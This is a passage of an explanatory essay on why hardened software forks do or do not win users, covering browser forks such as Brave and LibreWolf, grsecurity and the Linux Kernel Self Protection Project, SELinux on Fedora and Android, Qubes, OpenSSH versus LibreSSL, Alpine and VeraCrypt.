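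A fork that falls behind can lose compatibility with websites as well as security, and users notice a blocked website much sooner than a missing fix. In *Impact of the new 2-week release schedule on downstream fork integration* (Veiverys, 2026), Pettersen reports that sites display messages to Vivaldi's users saying their browser is obsolete, at least two weeks before the next Extended Stable version exists. The sites check only the version number, but an older version may contain all the newer fixes. Vivaldi was considering reporting a newer version number than its real one.

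Forks also benefit from the many fixes, because a team that keeps up gets the results of Google's and Mozilla's bug searches without running them itself. Those searches don't cover the code the fork has added. Its developers could scan that code themselves, starting with very simple prompts as Mozilla did, but dealing with the results takes more work. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort.

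### Which browsers found users

Brave is the only one of the privacy and security forks known to have a mass audience. It reported 122.55 million monthly users and 51 million daily users for July 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). No comparable monthly count seems to exist for the others. Tor Browser and Mullvad Browser try to make all their users look alike to websites, so it is hard to estimate from web traffic how many there are. The Tor Project estimates how many people connect to its network, which hides users' locations by sending their traffic through a chain of volunteer computers, but those figures include users of other programs.

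| Browser | Built on | Maintained by | Lag behind the original | Users or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | Chromium | A company | 1–2 days on computers, 2–7 on Android (autumn 2026) | 122.55 million a month |
| Tor Browser | Firefox | A non-profit | No figure | Active |
| Mullvad Browser | Firefox | A VPN company and the Tor Project | 1.3 days on average | Active |
| LibreWolf | Firefox | Volunteers | 1.7 days on average | Active |
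| ungoogled-chromium | Chromium | Volunteers | No figure | Active |
| Bromite | Chromium | Mainly one developer | No longer updated | Discontinued |

Bromite was an Android browser, based on Chromium, with a built-in ad blocker. Its releases stopped around the end of 2022, and every Chrome update after that added to the list of published flaws left unfixed in Bromite. Another developer continued the code as Cromite, but Bromite's users had to find out about it and switch. In *Forking Chromium*, Sellami reports seeing most personal forks abandoned at the first difficult upgrade, and Bromite lasted much longer than that.

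The table only weakly supports the view that lag decides a fork's fate. Bromite ended because its updates stopped. But LibreWolf and Mullvad Browser usually release updates within two days of Firefox and appear to have stayed small. If Samsung's browser was as far behind as the commenter claimed, its many users didn't leave because of it. Prompt updates don't seem to be enough to attract users, and users don't reliably leave when a browser falls behind, as the lemons argument predicts for a quality that buyers can't see.

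Delay can still lose a fork users by putting off the experts who advise them. Privacy Guides recommends Brave and Mullvad Browser but not LibreWolf, and the member who compared release dates named slow security fixes as the most common objection. Like Akerlof's skilled merchants, such reviewers can judge quality that most users can't. A single failed build may therefore hurt a fork's reputation more among reviewers than among users.

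### Why Brave grew

Brave blocks ads and trackers by default, and its users can see the difference on almost every page. The company credits its growth to concern about data privacy, frustration with tracking and faster browsing, according to iPhone in Canada's *Brave Browser Hits 100 Million Monthly Active Users* (2025). It also points to European rules that made phones offer a choice of browser, but does not list resistance to attack among the reasons.

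Brave also has a way to pay for engineers. It blocks other companies' ads and sells its own, which critics call parasitic, according to PPC Land (2026). In March 2025, the investor-research firm Sacra estimated Brave's revenue at about $100 million a year. Brave had some 80 million monthly users at the start of that year, so it earned about $1.25 per user. A fork that earned as much from each of 500,000 users would take in $625,000 a year, enough for perhaps three or four engineers. LibreWolf also blocks ads but doesn't sell any.

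Brave is better described as a privacy fork with a strong security record than as a hardened fork. It blocks some malicious advertising and releases updates faster than most forks. But hardening usually removes features, and Brave has added a cryptocurrency wallet, an AI assistant, a rewards scheme and a video-call service, each of which gives attackers more code to work on. Brave's success shows that a fork can win users with a benefit they see every day, but it is much weaker evidence that they will switch for protection they can't see.

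### What it takes to keep up

LibreWolf's record since the failed build shows that the work can take only a few people. A newcomer who didn't use the browser offered to help, and was soon testing its patches against the next Firefox version before Mozilla released it. In *LibreWolf (Firefox-Based Browser)*, a maintainer describes starting on the patches a few days before each release, after reading Mozilla's list of changes, which had 1,854 entries for Firefox 158. The maintainer also turns down features that would be hard to keep working. Users in the thread now praise the project for its speed.

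A small team can therefore match the original's pace if it makes few changes, automates most of its builds and always has somebody available. The last condition is the hardest for volunteers to meet, and LibreWolf met it only because a stranger offered to help.

Tor Browser and Mullvad Browser reduce the work in another way, by using Firefox's extended support release, which Mozilla updates with security fixes but no new features for about a year. Their developers do one large rebase a year and smaller ones in between, such as the update to Firefox 140.9 listed in Mullvad Browser's changelog for 24 March (Tor Project, 2026).

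Vivaldi shows how the work of updating a fork grows with the size of its changes. Its updates took three to four weeks, so if it followed Google's two-week cycle at that speed, each update would begin before the previous one was done. Each would bring fewer changes but need almost as much building and testing. According to its documentation, Brave limits this problem by keeping most of its code in a folder that Chromium's developers never touch and applying a smaller set of patches to Chromium itself.

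The easiest patch to maintain is one that the original project's developers have accepted, because they then maintain it themselves. Google's Souders suggested this to Pettersen, who answered that several of Vivaldi's proposals had been waiting more than two years for review. Mozilla has been more receptive to the Tor Project and has built some of Tor Browser's protections into Firefox.

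## The view that forks succeed by changing the original, and the evidence from Linux

One view is that a hardened fork is an experiment, to be judged by how many people its ideas end up protecting, whichever program those people run. On this view, the fork's own user count is the wrong measure of success. Once the original's developers have accepted a fork's patches, the fork's users have less reason to stay, so by that measure the fork becomes less successful.

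The fork's developers build a protection that the original's developers would not risk giving to everyone, and a few willing users run it. Their experience shows what the protection stops, what it breaks and how much it slows the machine. The original's developers can copy it, as MetaMask's developers did with transaction warnings, or write a faster version of their own. Everyone who installs the original's updates then gets the protection without having to choose it.

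A weak copy of a fork's protection can do more good than the fork itself, because far more people use the original. Suppose a fork blocks 80% of attacks on a million machines, while the original runs on two billion and its developers adopt a copy that blocks 1%. The copy does as much good as fully protecting 20 million machines, compared with 800,000 for the fork. Even if the copy arrived ten years after the fork, it would match the fork's total for that decade within five months, though it would not help people attacked during the delay. The fork deserves credit only for a copy that it caused or hastened, since the original's developers might have had the same idea anyway.

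### Address randomisation

Linux is a good test of this view because its developers argue on public mailing lists. Its best-known hardened variant began as two sets of patches to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A developer or group known only as the PaX Team started PaX in 2000. Brad Spengler started grsecurity in 2001 and combined PaX with protections of his own. Users applied the patches to the kernel's source code and compiled it themselves. When people asked why nobody forked Linux if its security was so bad, Spengler replied in *When Posturing Meets Reality* (2015) that grsecurity was such a fork.

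PaX's most widely copied idea is address-space layout randomisation. Many attacks exploit a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold. The excess can overwrite the return address, which tells the program where to continue after a function finishes. An attacker who controls that address can make the program run code of their choosing, but has to know where in memory that code is. Without randomisation, every copy of a program in a given Linux distribution has the same memory layout, so one attack works on all of them.

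Randomisation changes the program's memory layout each time it starts. A wrong guess at an address usually crashes the program, which PaX's design document describes as a benefit because the crash reveals the attack. If a target can be in any of N places and the layout changes after each crash, each guess succeeds with probability 1/N and the attacker needs N guesses on average.

Arjan van de Ven proposed address space randomisation for the mainline kernel, the official version that Linus Torvalds releases, in early 2005. According to *Address space randomization in 2.6*, a report on the Linux news site LWN, his patches moved shared libraries within a range of only one megabyte. Since libraries start at multiples of four kilobytes, they had 256 possible positions, and an attacker had a better than even chance of guessing the right one within 178 tries. PaX used 65,536 positions for the same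 memory. Van de Ven told critics that he wanted to get the mechanism accepted and tested first and would increase the range later. The kernel developer Ingo Molnar regarded randomisation mainly as "a tool to degrade the economy of automated remote attacks".

When someone suggested mentioning that the Linux randomisation patches were a simplified part of PaX, van de Ven (2005), in *Patch 0/6 virtual address space randomisation*, replied that they came from Exec-Shield, Red Hat's own set of kernel patches. Exec-Shield appeared about two years after PaX introduced randomisation. PaX may still have influenced it, but the reply shows how hard it is to establish whether a fork caused a change in the original.

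| Date | System | What it randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | PaX | Stack, libraries and suitably built programs |
| November 2003 | OpenBSD 3.4 | Part of each program's memory, by default |
| June 2005 | Linux 2.6.12 | Stack and libraries, within small ranges |
| January 2007 | Windows Vista | Programs whose makers opted in |
| October 2007 | Mac OS X 10.5 | Libraries |
| April 2008 | Ubuntu 8.04 | Also the heap and suitably built programs |
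| March 2014 | Linux 3.14 | The kernel's own position on PCs, as an option |
| July 2017 | Linux 4.12 | The same, by default |

Kees Cook, who worked on Ubuntu security, announced the 2008 step in *full ASLR in Hardy* (2008). That step completed the kernel's part of the work, but a program's own code could move only if its developers had compiled it to run at any address. Ubuntu did not compile most programs that way until 2016, and at first did so only for some processors, including those in 64-bit PCs. This made programs 5–10% slower on older 32-bit PCs because it used up one of the processor's few registers.

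Randomisation spread partly because it had few other drawbacks. isopenbsdsecu.re, a site that examines OpenBSD's defences, quotes the PaX Team as saying in 2011 that randomisation's good cost-benefit ratio was "due to its low cost, not due to its high benefit". Protections with greater drawbacks spread less easily.

### What the kernel's developers refused

PaX and grsecurity also contained many protections for the kernel itself. Most of these stayed out of mainline Linux for over a decade, and each side blamed the other.

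Torvalds objected to the form of the patches as much as to their content. In *thoughts on kernel security issues*, a discussion from January 2005, he wrote that some fixes in PaX made sense for the standard kernel and that he would take those, but not the whole patch. Spengler had talked to him about PaX but never sent individual pieces. Torvalds (2017) repeated the complaint in *More CONFIG_VMAP_STACK vulnerabilities, refcount_t UAF, and an ignored Secure Boot bypass*, calling the grsecurity patches "garbage" because nobody had split them up and rewriting a feature took less work than extracting it.

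Spengler agreed that he had never submitted the features, and pointed out that Torvalds could therefore hardly have refused them. He argued that working outside the official project had let him and the PaX Team move years ahead of it. He also denied that they ignored speed. Users could turn features on and off individually, and grsecurity had a performance mode that left out those whose benefit didn't justify the slowdown.

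In the *Use Linux for its security* discussion, a kernel maintainer explains why the bar for contributions was so high. The same kernel runs on phones and large database servers, so maintainers ask contributors to rework anything that helps one group at the expense of others. To illustrate the cultural obstacles, Cook noted in his conference slides, *Linux Kernel Self Protection Project* (2017), that the kernel's developers had taken 16 years to accept restrictions on symbolic links, file-system shortcuts that attackers can plant in shared folders to trick privileged programs.

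At a meeting of senior developers in 2015, Ted Ts'o asked whether they were now willing to add "painful security stuff". Corbet (2015) reports in *Security part 2* that James Bottomley thought some resistance was necessary because security is a trade-off. Others pointed out that hardening tends to hide diagnostic information companies need for technical support, and that many companies would choose support over security.

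### The Kernel Self Protection Project

On 5 November 2015 *The Washington Post* published a long article on the weak security of the Linux kernel. The same day Cook, by then at Google, announced a project to bring protections into the mainline kernel. In *Kernel Self Protection Project*, Cook (2015) wrote that most of them were "found in PaX and Grsecurity" and named the ones to start with. The Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for widely used free software, was ready to pay for some of the work. Two years later about 12 organisations and 10 individuals were working on some 20 technologies.

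| Protection in PaX or grsecurity | Mainline counterpart | Limits of the mainline version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses oversized copies between the kernel and programs | 4.8, October 2016 | Narrower than PaX's version |
| Catches overflows of the kernel's stack | 4.9, December 2016 | 64-bit ARM waited until 4.14, November 2017 |
| Stops counters of memory users from overflowing | 4.11 to 4.13, 2017 | Full checking was optional |
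| Erases the kernel's stack after each request from a program | 4.20, December 2018 | Optional, because of its cost |
| Restricts where kernel functions may return to | None when the public patches ended in 2017 | Needed changes across the kernel |

The stack-erasing protection shows what a single transfer involved. The kernel keeps temporary data on its stack while it handles a program's request, and leftovers can leak secrets or help an attacker take control. PaX's STACKLEAK feature wiped them. Alexander Popov of the security company Positive Technologies extracted it from the last public version of grsecurity and spent well over a year getting it accepted. *Between the Millstones* (Popov, 2018) reports that with the protection, building the kernel took 0.85% longer, and a test that does little except pass messages between processes took 4.3% longer. Torvalds merged the patch, remarking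 that he "didn't hate it enough not to pull it", but it had lost one of its checks by then. Popov had funded the work himself, and he listed his illusion that people would appreciate it among the things that had not worked.

Popov had earlier proposed a check for a common memory error, which met objections about speed until Cook got it in as an option. Ubuntu and Fedora then turned the option on for all their users. Torvalds's agreement alone did not protect anyone, because a distributor also had to enable the feature.

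Outside review improved some of the protections that Linux took from grsecurity. Since 2010 grsecurity had limited the stack size of setuid programs, which run with their owner's rights (often the administrator's) no matter who starts them. In 2017 Cook found that an attacker could get around the limit by having a second thread change it while the program was starting, a flaw nobody had noticed in seven years. The mainline version took 15 patches, had at least seven reviewers and left the kernel with less code than before.

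That case weakens the idea that a fork proves its protections work. Cook drew a comparison with email servers that wait a moment before greeting a sender. The delay exposes spam programs, which don't wait for the greeting, but spammers would adapt if all servers used it. Attackers likewise have little reason to study a defence that few machines use, so a fork's clean record may be due more to its obscurity than to its strength.

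### Why grsecurity closed

Grsecurity stopped releasing public patches in two steps. In 2015 Spengler limited the stable versions to sponsors, after complaining that a company was selling a modified and outdated kernel under grsecurity's name. An announcement reposted in *Grsecurity stable patches to be limited to sponsors* describes one of the company's employees asking for free help on grsecurity's forum. On 26 April 2017 the test patches went private too, and Linux 4.9 was the last kernel with a public version.

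grsecurity's *Passing the Baton* (2017) gave as reasons a wish to let newcomers experiment and to concentrate on new defences. It recommended a paid subscription to businesses that relied on the free patches, and told people who did not want to pay that no alternative came close.

Cegiełka (2017) passed on the news to the Kernel Self Protection Project's mailing list in *It looks like there will be no more public versions of PaX*. There, Mathias Krause, who had contributed code to grsecurity, blamed the project. He argued that its developers changed each feature as they merged it, so Spengler and the PaX Team had to reconcile their own version with an altered copy at every update. They also lost control of code that other people might weaken by mistake. Krause thought the project was well intentioned but had left his own systems less secure.

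Cook rejected this. With every release, grsecurity had received tens of thousands of changes from mainline developers for free. Reviewers had found faults in features proposed for the mainline kernel, including a crash in grsecurity's counter protection, and grsecurity could use the fixes. Where the mainline kernel had its own version of a feature, Spengler and the PaX Team had often chosen it over theirs. Cook had twice asked them how to make their merging easier and received no answer. He thought the closure showed why protections belonged in the mainline kernel, since "Forks of projects might disappear at any time."

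Spengler replied to Torvalds in June. He wrote that the kernel's developers drew salaries from large companies, while he and the PaX Team worked unpaid and owed them nothing beyond what the licence required. According to Spengler (2017), all they had received in return for nearly two years of copying was one incomplete correction of a typing error. He described the copies as watered down, citing a product from Wind River, a company taking part in the project. The product's kernel included a weakened version of one PaX feature and a protection that had introduced a security hole. Spengler's patches fixed a fault in a sound driver that the mainline kernel still had.

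Both sides have evidence, but they measured different things. Spengler and Krause compared the protection on individual machines, and by that standard Linux's copies of grsecurity's features were clearly worse. Cook counted the people protected, as did Rik van Riel of Red Hat, who compared "a few tens of thousands" of grsecurity systems with more than a billion Android devices. Van Riel (2017) withdrew the first figure the next day because others had suggested there were millions, but he kept his conclusion because even millions were a tiny fraction of all Linux machines.

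Linux's counterparts to grsecurity's protections took years to reach a billion devices. In 2017 the vast majority of the more than two billion Android devices still ran Linux 3.4, which dated from 2012 and had none of the features in the table. By September 2021 most of the more than three billion Android devices ran version 4.14, according to *Kernel Self-Protection Project* (Cook, 2021). More than 1.5 billion devices therefore had a kernel that contained the early counterparts about four years after that version's release, though some makers may have left the optional ones off.

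It is uncertain whether grsecurity stopped publishing its patches because the mainline kernel was absorbing its features. The first restriction came before Cook's project existed and concerned a trademark. But Spengler's company sells security features that the free kernel lacks, so each one that reaches the mainline kernel reduces the value of its product. Publishing the patches also gave mainline developers code to copy. If copying makes it unprofitable to publish new ideas, the original's developers eventually run out of ideas to copy. Linux has had other sources of ideas, including chip makers and university researchers, but Popov still had to take STACKLEAK from the last public grsecurity patch.

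Users of grsecurity's free version lost the most. *End of official PaX and grsecurity support in Arch Linux* announced that the distribution would drop its PaX and grsecurity packages because outdated ones would contain known security holes. Users could pay for grsecurity, stay on an ageing kernel, or return to a mainline kernel with fewer protections.

### SELinux

SELinux reached far more machines than grsecurity, and its makers never tried to win users for a separate version. SELinux implements mandatory access control. On an ordinary Linux system, a program can do whatever the person who started it can do, and one with administrator rights can do nearly anything. SELinux labels each process with a domain and each file with a type. A central policy lists what each domain may do to each type, and the kernel refuses everything else, even to the administrator. An attacker who takes over a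 confined web server can reach only the files the policy allows that server.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed the design in the 1990s with outside companies and the University of Utah, and published it as a modification of Linux on 22 December 2000. According to Red Hat, government agencies that needed such controls had until then bought "trusted" versions of commercial Unix systems, which vendors produced at great expense for a few customers. The NSA wanted to move away from these hardened variants by putting the controls into a widely used system.

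Torvalds did not want to commit the kernel to one security design, so he asked for a framework that could support different designs. According to Red Hat's *Brief Background and History of SELinux*, the first SELinux stored its labels in an unused field of one file system, which would have required changing every other file system too. Its developers moved the labels to a separate file and then to a general feature for attaching extra information to files. In August 2003, SELinux entered the test versions of Linux 2.6. The NSA rebuilt its code until the maintainers would take it, which Spengler refused to do, and it had staff and partners such as Red Hat to do the work.

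Fedora, the free distribution that Red Hat sponsors, tried a strict SELinux policy covering the whole system in test versions of Fedora Core 2 in early 2004. Red Hat's Walters (2004) wrote in *please try SELinux again* that the policy broke so much that a high percentage of Fedora's developers turned SELinux off. The finished release left SELinux disabled. One participant in the *Core 2 SELinux installation* discussion warned that this would produce two diverging systems, like the old split between trusted and mainstream products.

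Fedora Core 3, released that November, solved the problem by protecting less. Its "targeted" policy confined a few network-facing services, such as the web server, and did not restrict ordinary users' sessions. SELinux was on by default. Fedora's documentation in those years put the slowdown at around 7% for an untuned system. Many administrators still turned SELinux off when it blocked something, and installation guides for server software often told them to, but it stayed on for everyone who kept the default setting.

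The same sequence occurred with Android within three years. The NSA published a version of Android with SELinux on 6 January 2012, and Google invited the agency to submit the changes three days later (Smalley, 2014, *Security Enhancements (SE) for Android*). Samsung began working with the NSA that March and shipped the first phone containing the code, the Galaxy S4, in April 2013.

| Android version | Release | What SELinux did |
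|---|---|---|
| 4.2 and earlier | Until early 2013 | Off |
| 4.3 | July 2013 | Logged violations but blocked none |
| 4.4 | October 2013 | Blocked violations by four critical system services |
| 5.0 | November 2014 | Blocked violations by every process, in more than 60 domains |

The logging stage let developers find what the policy would break before it broke anything. Coverage then rose quickly. On the Nexus 5, Android 4.4.2 confined 4 of 48 domains, and the development version in early 2014 confined 43 of 61. Android Open Source Project documentation describes SELinux as fully enforced since version 5.0, which came out fourteen years after the NSA first released SELinux. Google's compatibility tests check phone makers' policies. Phone owners can't switch SELinux off without modifying the system, and they have little reason to, because app developers had to make their apps work under the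 policy. Nearly every Android phone now in use enforces SELinux.

The NSA's version of Android, SE for Android, then stopped maintaining separate branches because its changes were in the main Android code, and the project sent developers to Google's branches. It would count as a failure if forks were judged only by whether they survive.

### Hardened distributions

Few hardened distributions have had similar influence. Hardened Gentoo, a variant of the Gentoo distribution, comes closest. Its volunteers combined the grsecurity kernel with programs compiled to run at any address and repaired the software that failed under PaX's stricter memory rules. *Passing the Baton* (Spengler and PaX Team, 2017) calls this work under-appreciated and says that SELinux and others later benefited from it. Gentoo removed the hardened kernel in 2017, after the grsecurity patches went private. Later that year,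 building programs to run at any address, one of Hardened Gentoo's main ideas, became the default in ordinary Gentoo.

Subgraph OS, a desktop system based on Debian, also relied on a grsecurity kernel and ran risky programs in sandboxes. It never got beyond test releases, the last in 2017. Kicksecure, also based on Debian, and secureblue, which hardens Fedora's desktop images, are still active. Both mostly add tighter settings and protections to a distribution that other people maintain, which keeps their work manageable. Secureblue starts with SELinux enforcing because Fedora does.

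Qubes OS goes furthest. It runs work, banking and casual browsing in separate virtual machines, so that an attacker who breaks into one can't read the others. The developers estimate its users by counting the internet addresses that contact the update servers each month. Many Qubes users update through Tor, which hides their addresses, so the project knows only how many requests they send. As Qubes OS's *Statistics* explains, it assumes that Tor users send as many requests per person as everyone else:

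**Tor users = Tor requests × (other users ÷ other requests)**

If 30,000 addresses sent 300,000 requests and another 100,000 requests came through Tor, the estimate would be 40,000 users. This estimate has the usual errors of counting by network address, and it leaves out users who connect directly to a mirror, a copy of the update server. The published graph has shown tens of thousands of users a month in recent years.

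Qubes has existed since the early 2010s, but no major desktop system has adopted its design. The Linux kernel's maintainers could add a check on copied memory without changing anything else, whereas Qubes's protection depends on how the whole system is arranged. Qubes also needs a lot of memory, and users must decide which compartment each task belongs in. A fork of this kind can keep a small group of users, but its changes are too large for the original's developers to merge.

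### Tor Browser and Firefox

Firefox provides a second test because its developers deliberately adopted a fork's work. In 2016, Mozilla and the Tor Project began moving Tor Browser's patches into Firefox in an effort called Tor Uplift. Mozilla put the features behind settings that were off by default, so Tor Browser could turn on a setting where it had once needed a patch, and ordinary Firefox users noticed no change.

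One of the first was first-party isolation, which keeps cookies and other stored data separate for each site in the address bar. An advertising company with code on two sites then can't use a cookie to connect a person's visits to both. The strict version broke some logins that rely on a shared account, so Mozilla wrote one with exceptions, called Total Cookie Protection. It became the default for desktop users in June 2022, when Firefox had roughly 200 million users a month. As with Fedora's targeted policy, the default version was weaker than the one the specialists had wanted.

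Mozilla has kept full fingerprinting resistance off by default in Firefox, partly because it makes sites show the wrong time or work badly. The feature hides details such as the time zone and exact window size, which websites can combine to recognise a visitor without cookies. It protects people by making them look alike, so a Firefox user who turns it on when few others do may become easier to recognise. Everyone using Tor Browser has it, which is one reason for the fork to continue after Firefox has successfully copied from it for years.

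## The view that whoever ships the software decides, and the forks that won

SELinux protects billions of phones because Google turned it on, and their owners never had to decide anything. The last of the five explanations is that hardened software usually spreads this way. Most people use whatever a phone maker, an employer or a Linux distribution has installed, so a hardened variant wins when one of these organisations picks it, and it matters little whether users care about security. Motorola's partnership with GrapheneOS won't test this explanation, because buyers will have to install the system themselves.

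### How well defaults hold people

The view assumes that people keep the program they start with. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this on 2,354 desktop users in the United States, 96% of whom searched mostly on Google. A browser extension recorded which search engine they used until two months after the experiment began.

The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Bing. They offered another group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days, nobody paid them or reminded them to switch back. Among those who had accepted, Bing's share was 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. So about 37% of everyone who got the offer still used Bing after two months, roughly thirty times the share who chose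 it when asked.

Among the people who stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered, and 38% said they preferred it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users are persistently inattentive, meaning they stay with the default even if they would strongly prefer something else. Other users found Bing better than they had expected.

Inattention should keep users on a hardened variant as well as it kept users on Bing. Learning from use would do less to keep them, because they can't see that a browser is safer, though they can find out that everything they need still works.

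Search engines are unusually easy to swap, and the participants were paid survey-takers with more education than average. Defaults can also harm users. The researchers' model predicts that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points and leave the average consumer $73 a year worse off, because many people would keep using an engine they like less.

### OpenSSH

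OpenBSD's developers have made two well-known hardened forks, OpenSSH and LibreSSL. They are useful to compare because only OpenSSH replaced its original.

SSH is a way to log in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Tatu Ylönen wrote the first version in 1995 and gave it away, but released later versions under increasingly strict licences. According to OpenSSH's project history, version 1.2.12 was the last one free enough to reuse. One later licence forbade Windows and DOS versions, and others required companies to buy a commercial edition. In early 1999 Björn Grönvall went back to 1.2.12 and started fixing its bugs. OpenBSD's developers copied his code on 26 September 1999, audited it as they did the rest of their system, and shipped it with OpenBSD 2.6 on 1 December.

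Other operating systems adopted OpenSSH almost at once. When FreeBSD (1999) added it to its software collection that autumn, the developer described it as "more secure, has a better license, and is actively maintained". Miller (2005) recalled in *The OpenSSH project turns five years old* that most free operating systems shipped it within its first year. FreeBSD's developer listed security first, but the licence probably mattered most to most distributors. They could not give every user a program that some would have had to pay for, so OpenSSH was the only up-to-date version they could include.

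| Date | OpenSSH | SSH.com (Ylönen's company) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2001 | 17.4% | 80.3% |
| Winter 2001–02 | 59.4% | 37.3% |
| September 2004 | Over 88% | No figure |
| July 2008 | About 81% | About 2% |
| February 2026 | Just over 90% | No figure |

The shares are of SSH servers that answered a scan of the internet, not of the people who log in to them. The first two rows come from Gross's *OpenSSH's de Raadt*, and the third from a news report copied to Slashdot. The last two come from OpenSSH's *Statistics from the current scan results* (2008) and Noodén's *OpenSSH deployment trivia* (2026), which used Shodan, a database of machines connected to the internet. The scans differ in method, and OpenSSH's own developers ran several of them, so differences of a few points mean little. But a change from 17% to 59% in about a year is far too big to be an artefact of the method.

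Administrators could switch one machine at a time because both programs used the same protocol, the agreed form of the messages between the two computers. A server running OpenSSH accepted logins from SSH.com's program and the other way round. The newer protocol, SSH-2, fixed design flaws in the first one, and from June 2000 OpenSSH supported both. Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *ScanSSH*, scanned more than two million random addresses a month and found that OpenSSH servers with SSH-2 rose from 1.7% of all SSH servers in July 2000 to 30% in June 2001. (Provos was himself an OpenSSH developer.)

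A serious hole in most versions of SSH, disclosed in February 2001, may have sped up the switch to OpenSSH. Provos and Honeyman found that 90% of the SSH servers at the University of Michigan had known security problems that month. They sent administrators lists of vulnerable machines, and after two months the share was below 20%. Administrators who had to install new software anyway could change supplier with almost no extra work.

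Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's leader, gave Gross four reasons for the shift. Most major Linux distributions installed OpenSSH by default. SSH.com had tried to enforce its trademark against the project, which alarmed companies that shipped either program. SSH.com's software had a security hole on Sun's Solaris system that OpenSSH didn't have. Many people had never paid for the old version and saw no reason to start. De Raadt had an obvious interest in this account, and Ylönen didn't answer Gross's emails, but only one of the four reasons, the Solaris hole, was about security.

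### LibreSSL

OpenSSL is a library of functions that other programs call for encryption, and a large share of the world's web servers rely on it. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a missing length check that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and private keys. OpenBSD's developers forked the library that month as LibreSSL.

LibreSSL's developers denied that Heartbleed was the reason for the fork. In *LibreSSL*, a talk from that autumn, Unangst said he would not fork a project over one missing check. According to *LibreSSL at BSDCan*, notes on an earlier talk by Bob Beck, the final straw was OpenSSL's own layer for managing memory. By default it never really gave memory back, which prevented testing tools from spotting errors.

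According to OpenBSD's slides, OpenSSL had 388,000 lines of C code, and OpenBSD's developers deleted about 90,000 of them in the first 30 days. Some of the benefit showed within weeks. In May 2014 Unangst removed part of the support for SRP, a way to log in with a password, and in July somebody reported a crash in the code he had removed. He deleted the rest of SRP on 28 July. Three days later two researchers found a remotely exploitable overflow in that code.

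OpenBSD still uses LibreSSL, and Apple includes it in macOS. Among Linux distributions, Void switched to it after Heartbleed, Gentoo offered it as an alternative, and Alpine adopted it in December 2016 (Nestor 2016, *Alpine Linux 3.5 Hits the Streets with ZFS Support as Root*). All three later dropped it. Copa (2019) announced Alpine's return to OpenSSL in *Alpine Linux 3.9.0 Released*. In January 2021, Corbet called LibreSSL "an idea whose time may never come in the Linux world" in *LibreSSL languishes on Linux*.

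Void Linux's *Switching back to OpenSSL* (2021) gives the fullest account of why a distribution dropped LibreSSL. Most software is written for OpenSSL, so Void's volunteers had to patch programs to work with LibreSSL, and a mistake in such a patch could itself open a security hole. Their version of Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs, needed heavy patching, and the next version would have too. OpenVPN had connection problems. LibreSSL was also slower to fully support new standards such as TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol behind secure websites. As other distributions dropped LibreSSL, fewer people remained to share the work.

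In *Discontinuing LibreSSL support?*, Górny (2020) wrote that Gentoo packages kept breaking with LibreSSL because hardly anyone used it, and hardly anyone used it because the benefit did not justify the breakage. He also objected that many of the fixes got a program to build by turning off a feature, which nobody ever turned back on.

Meanwhile, OpenSSL had improved. Before Heartbleed, the foundation behind it received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer, according to Communications of the ACM. It relied on consulting work and had never made more than $1 million in a year. After Heartbleed, the Core Infrastructure Initiative funded two full-time people for three years and a security audit. OpenSSL (2023) reported that just over 70 support contracts were by then funding eight full-time consultants. Many of the customers wanted fixes for old versions or a government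 certificate for their encryption, and a volunteer fork would find it hard to sell either. Górny thought LibreSSL might have been something new in 2014, but that "today, OpenSSL is alive and kicking".

The same developers made OpenSSH and LibreSSL using the same methods, so their skill and reputation can't explain why only OpenSSH displaced its original. The two cases differed in at least three ways. Ylönen's licence kept distributors from shipping SSH freely, while anyone could still ship OpenSSL. An SSH server has to follow a published protocol, whereas a replacement library has to match every function that other programs call, and OpenSSL's developers kept adding functions. OpenSSL also got money and staff after the Heartbleed bug, while SSH.com responded to OpenSSH with a trademark claim. Any one of these differences could have been enough to explain the outcome.

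The outcomes fit the view that distributors decide. Void told its users that most of them should notice no change, and Alpine's users got LibreSSL and lost it again through ordinary upgrades. The distributors' reasons were compatibility, the work of keeping up, and improvements in OpenSSL itself. The view is right about who made the choice, but the other explanations are needed to predict what distributors will choose.

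### Alpine Linux

Alpine is a small Linux distribution that its developers have long advertised as security-oriented. They compiled its programs with protections against memory attacks and for years shipped a kernel with the grsecurity patches. Some early users ran it on routers, but its mass audience came with containers, which became popular after Docker's release in 2013. A container packages an application with the files it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine. Developers usually build it on a base image, a ready-made minimal system that they download.

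Alpine's developers promote their image chiefly on its size. Alpine Linux's *docker-alpine* lists Alpine at 5.58 megabytes, Ubuntu at 64.2, Debian at 114 and CentOS at 202. Landmeter, an Alpine developer interviewed by Equinix, estimated that around half of all container images were built with Alpine. That is one developer's guess, and the number of images is a poor guide to how many are running, but Alpine is clearly very common.

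A smaller image is somewhat more secure because it contains fewer programs to attack. But containers use the kernel of the machine they run on, so Alpine's best-known hardening, its grsecurity kernel, did not protect people who used Alpine only as a base image.

Compatibility is also less of a problem for containers than for phone systems. Alpine uses a smaller version of the C library than most distributions do, and some programs don't work with it. Docker recommends the image for developers who don't need "uncompromising compatibility". But a container usually holds only one application. If 98% of programs work on Alpine, a developer has a 98% chance of no trouble, while someone who depends on 40 phone apps would have a 45% chance at the same rate. If a program doesn't work, the developer can use another base image for that container and keep Alpine for the rest.

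### VeraCrypt

VeraCrypt won its users without a distributor. It is a fork of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program whose anonymous developers abandoned it in May 2014, warning that it might contain unfixed security problems. Mounir Idrassi had started VeraCrypt the year before, partly to make it harder for an attacker to guess passwords. VeraCrypt looked almost the same as TrueCrypt and could soon open disks that TrueCrypt had encrypted, so users could leave a program nobody was repairing and still read their files. Brinkmann (2026), in *VeraCrypt developer claims that Microsoft has terminated his account*, calls it one of TrueCrypt's successors, and it is the best known of them.

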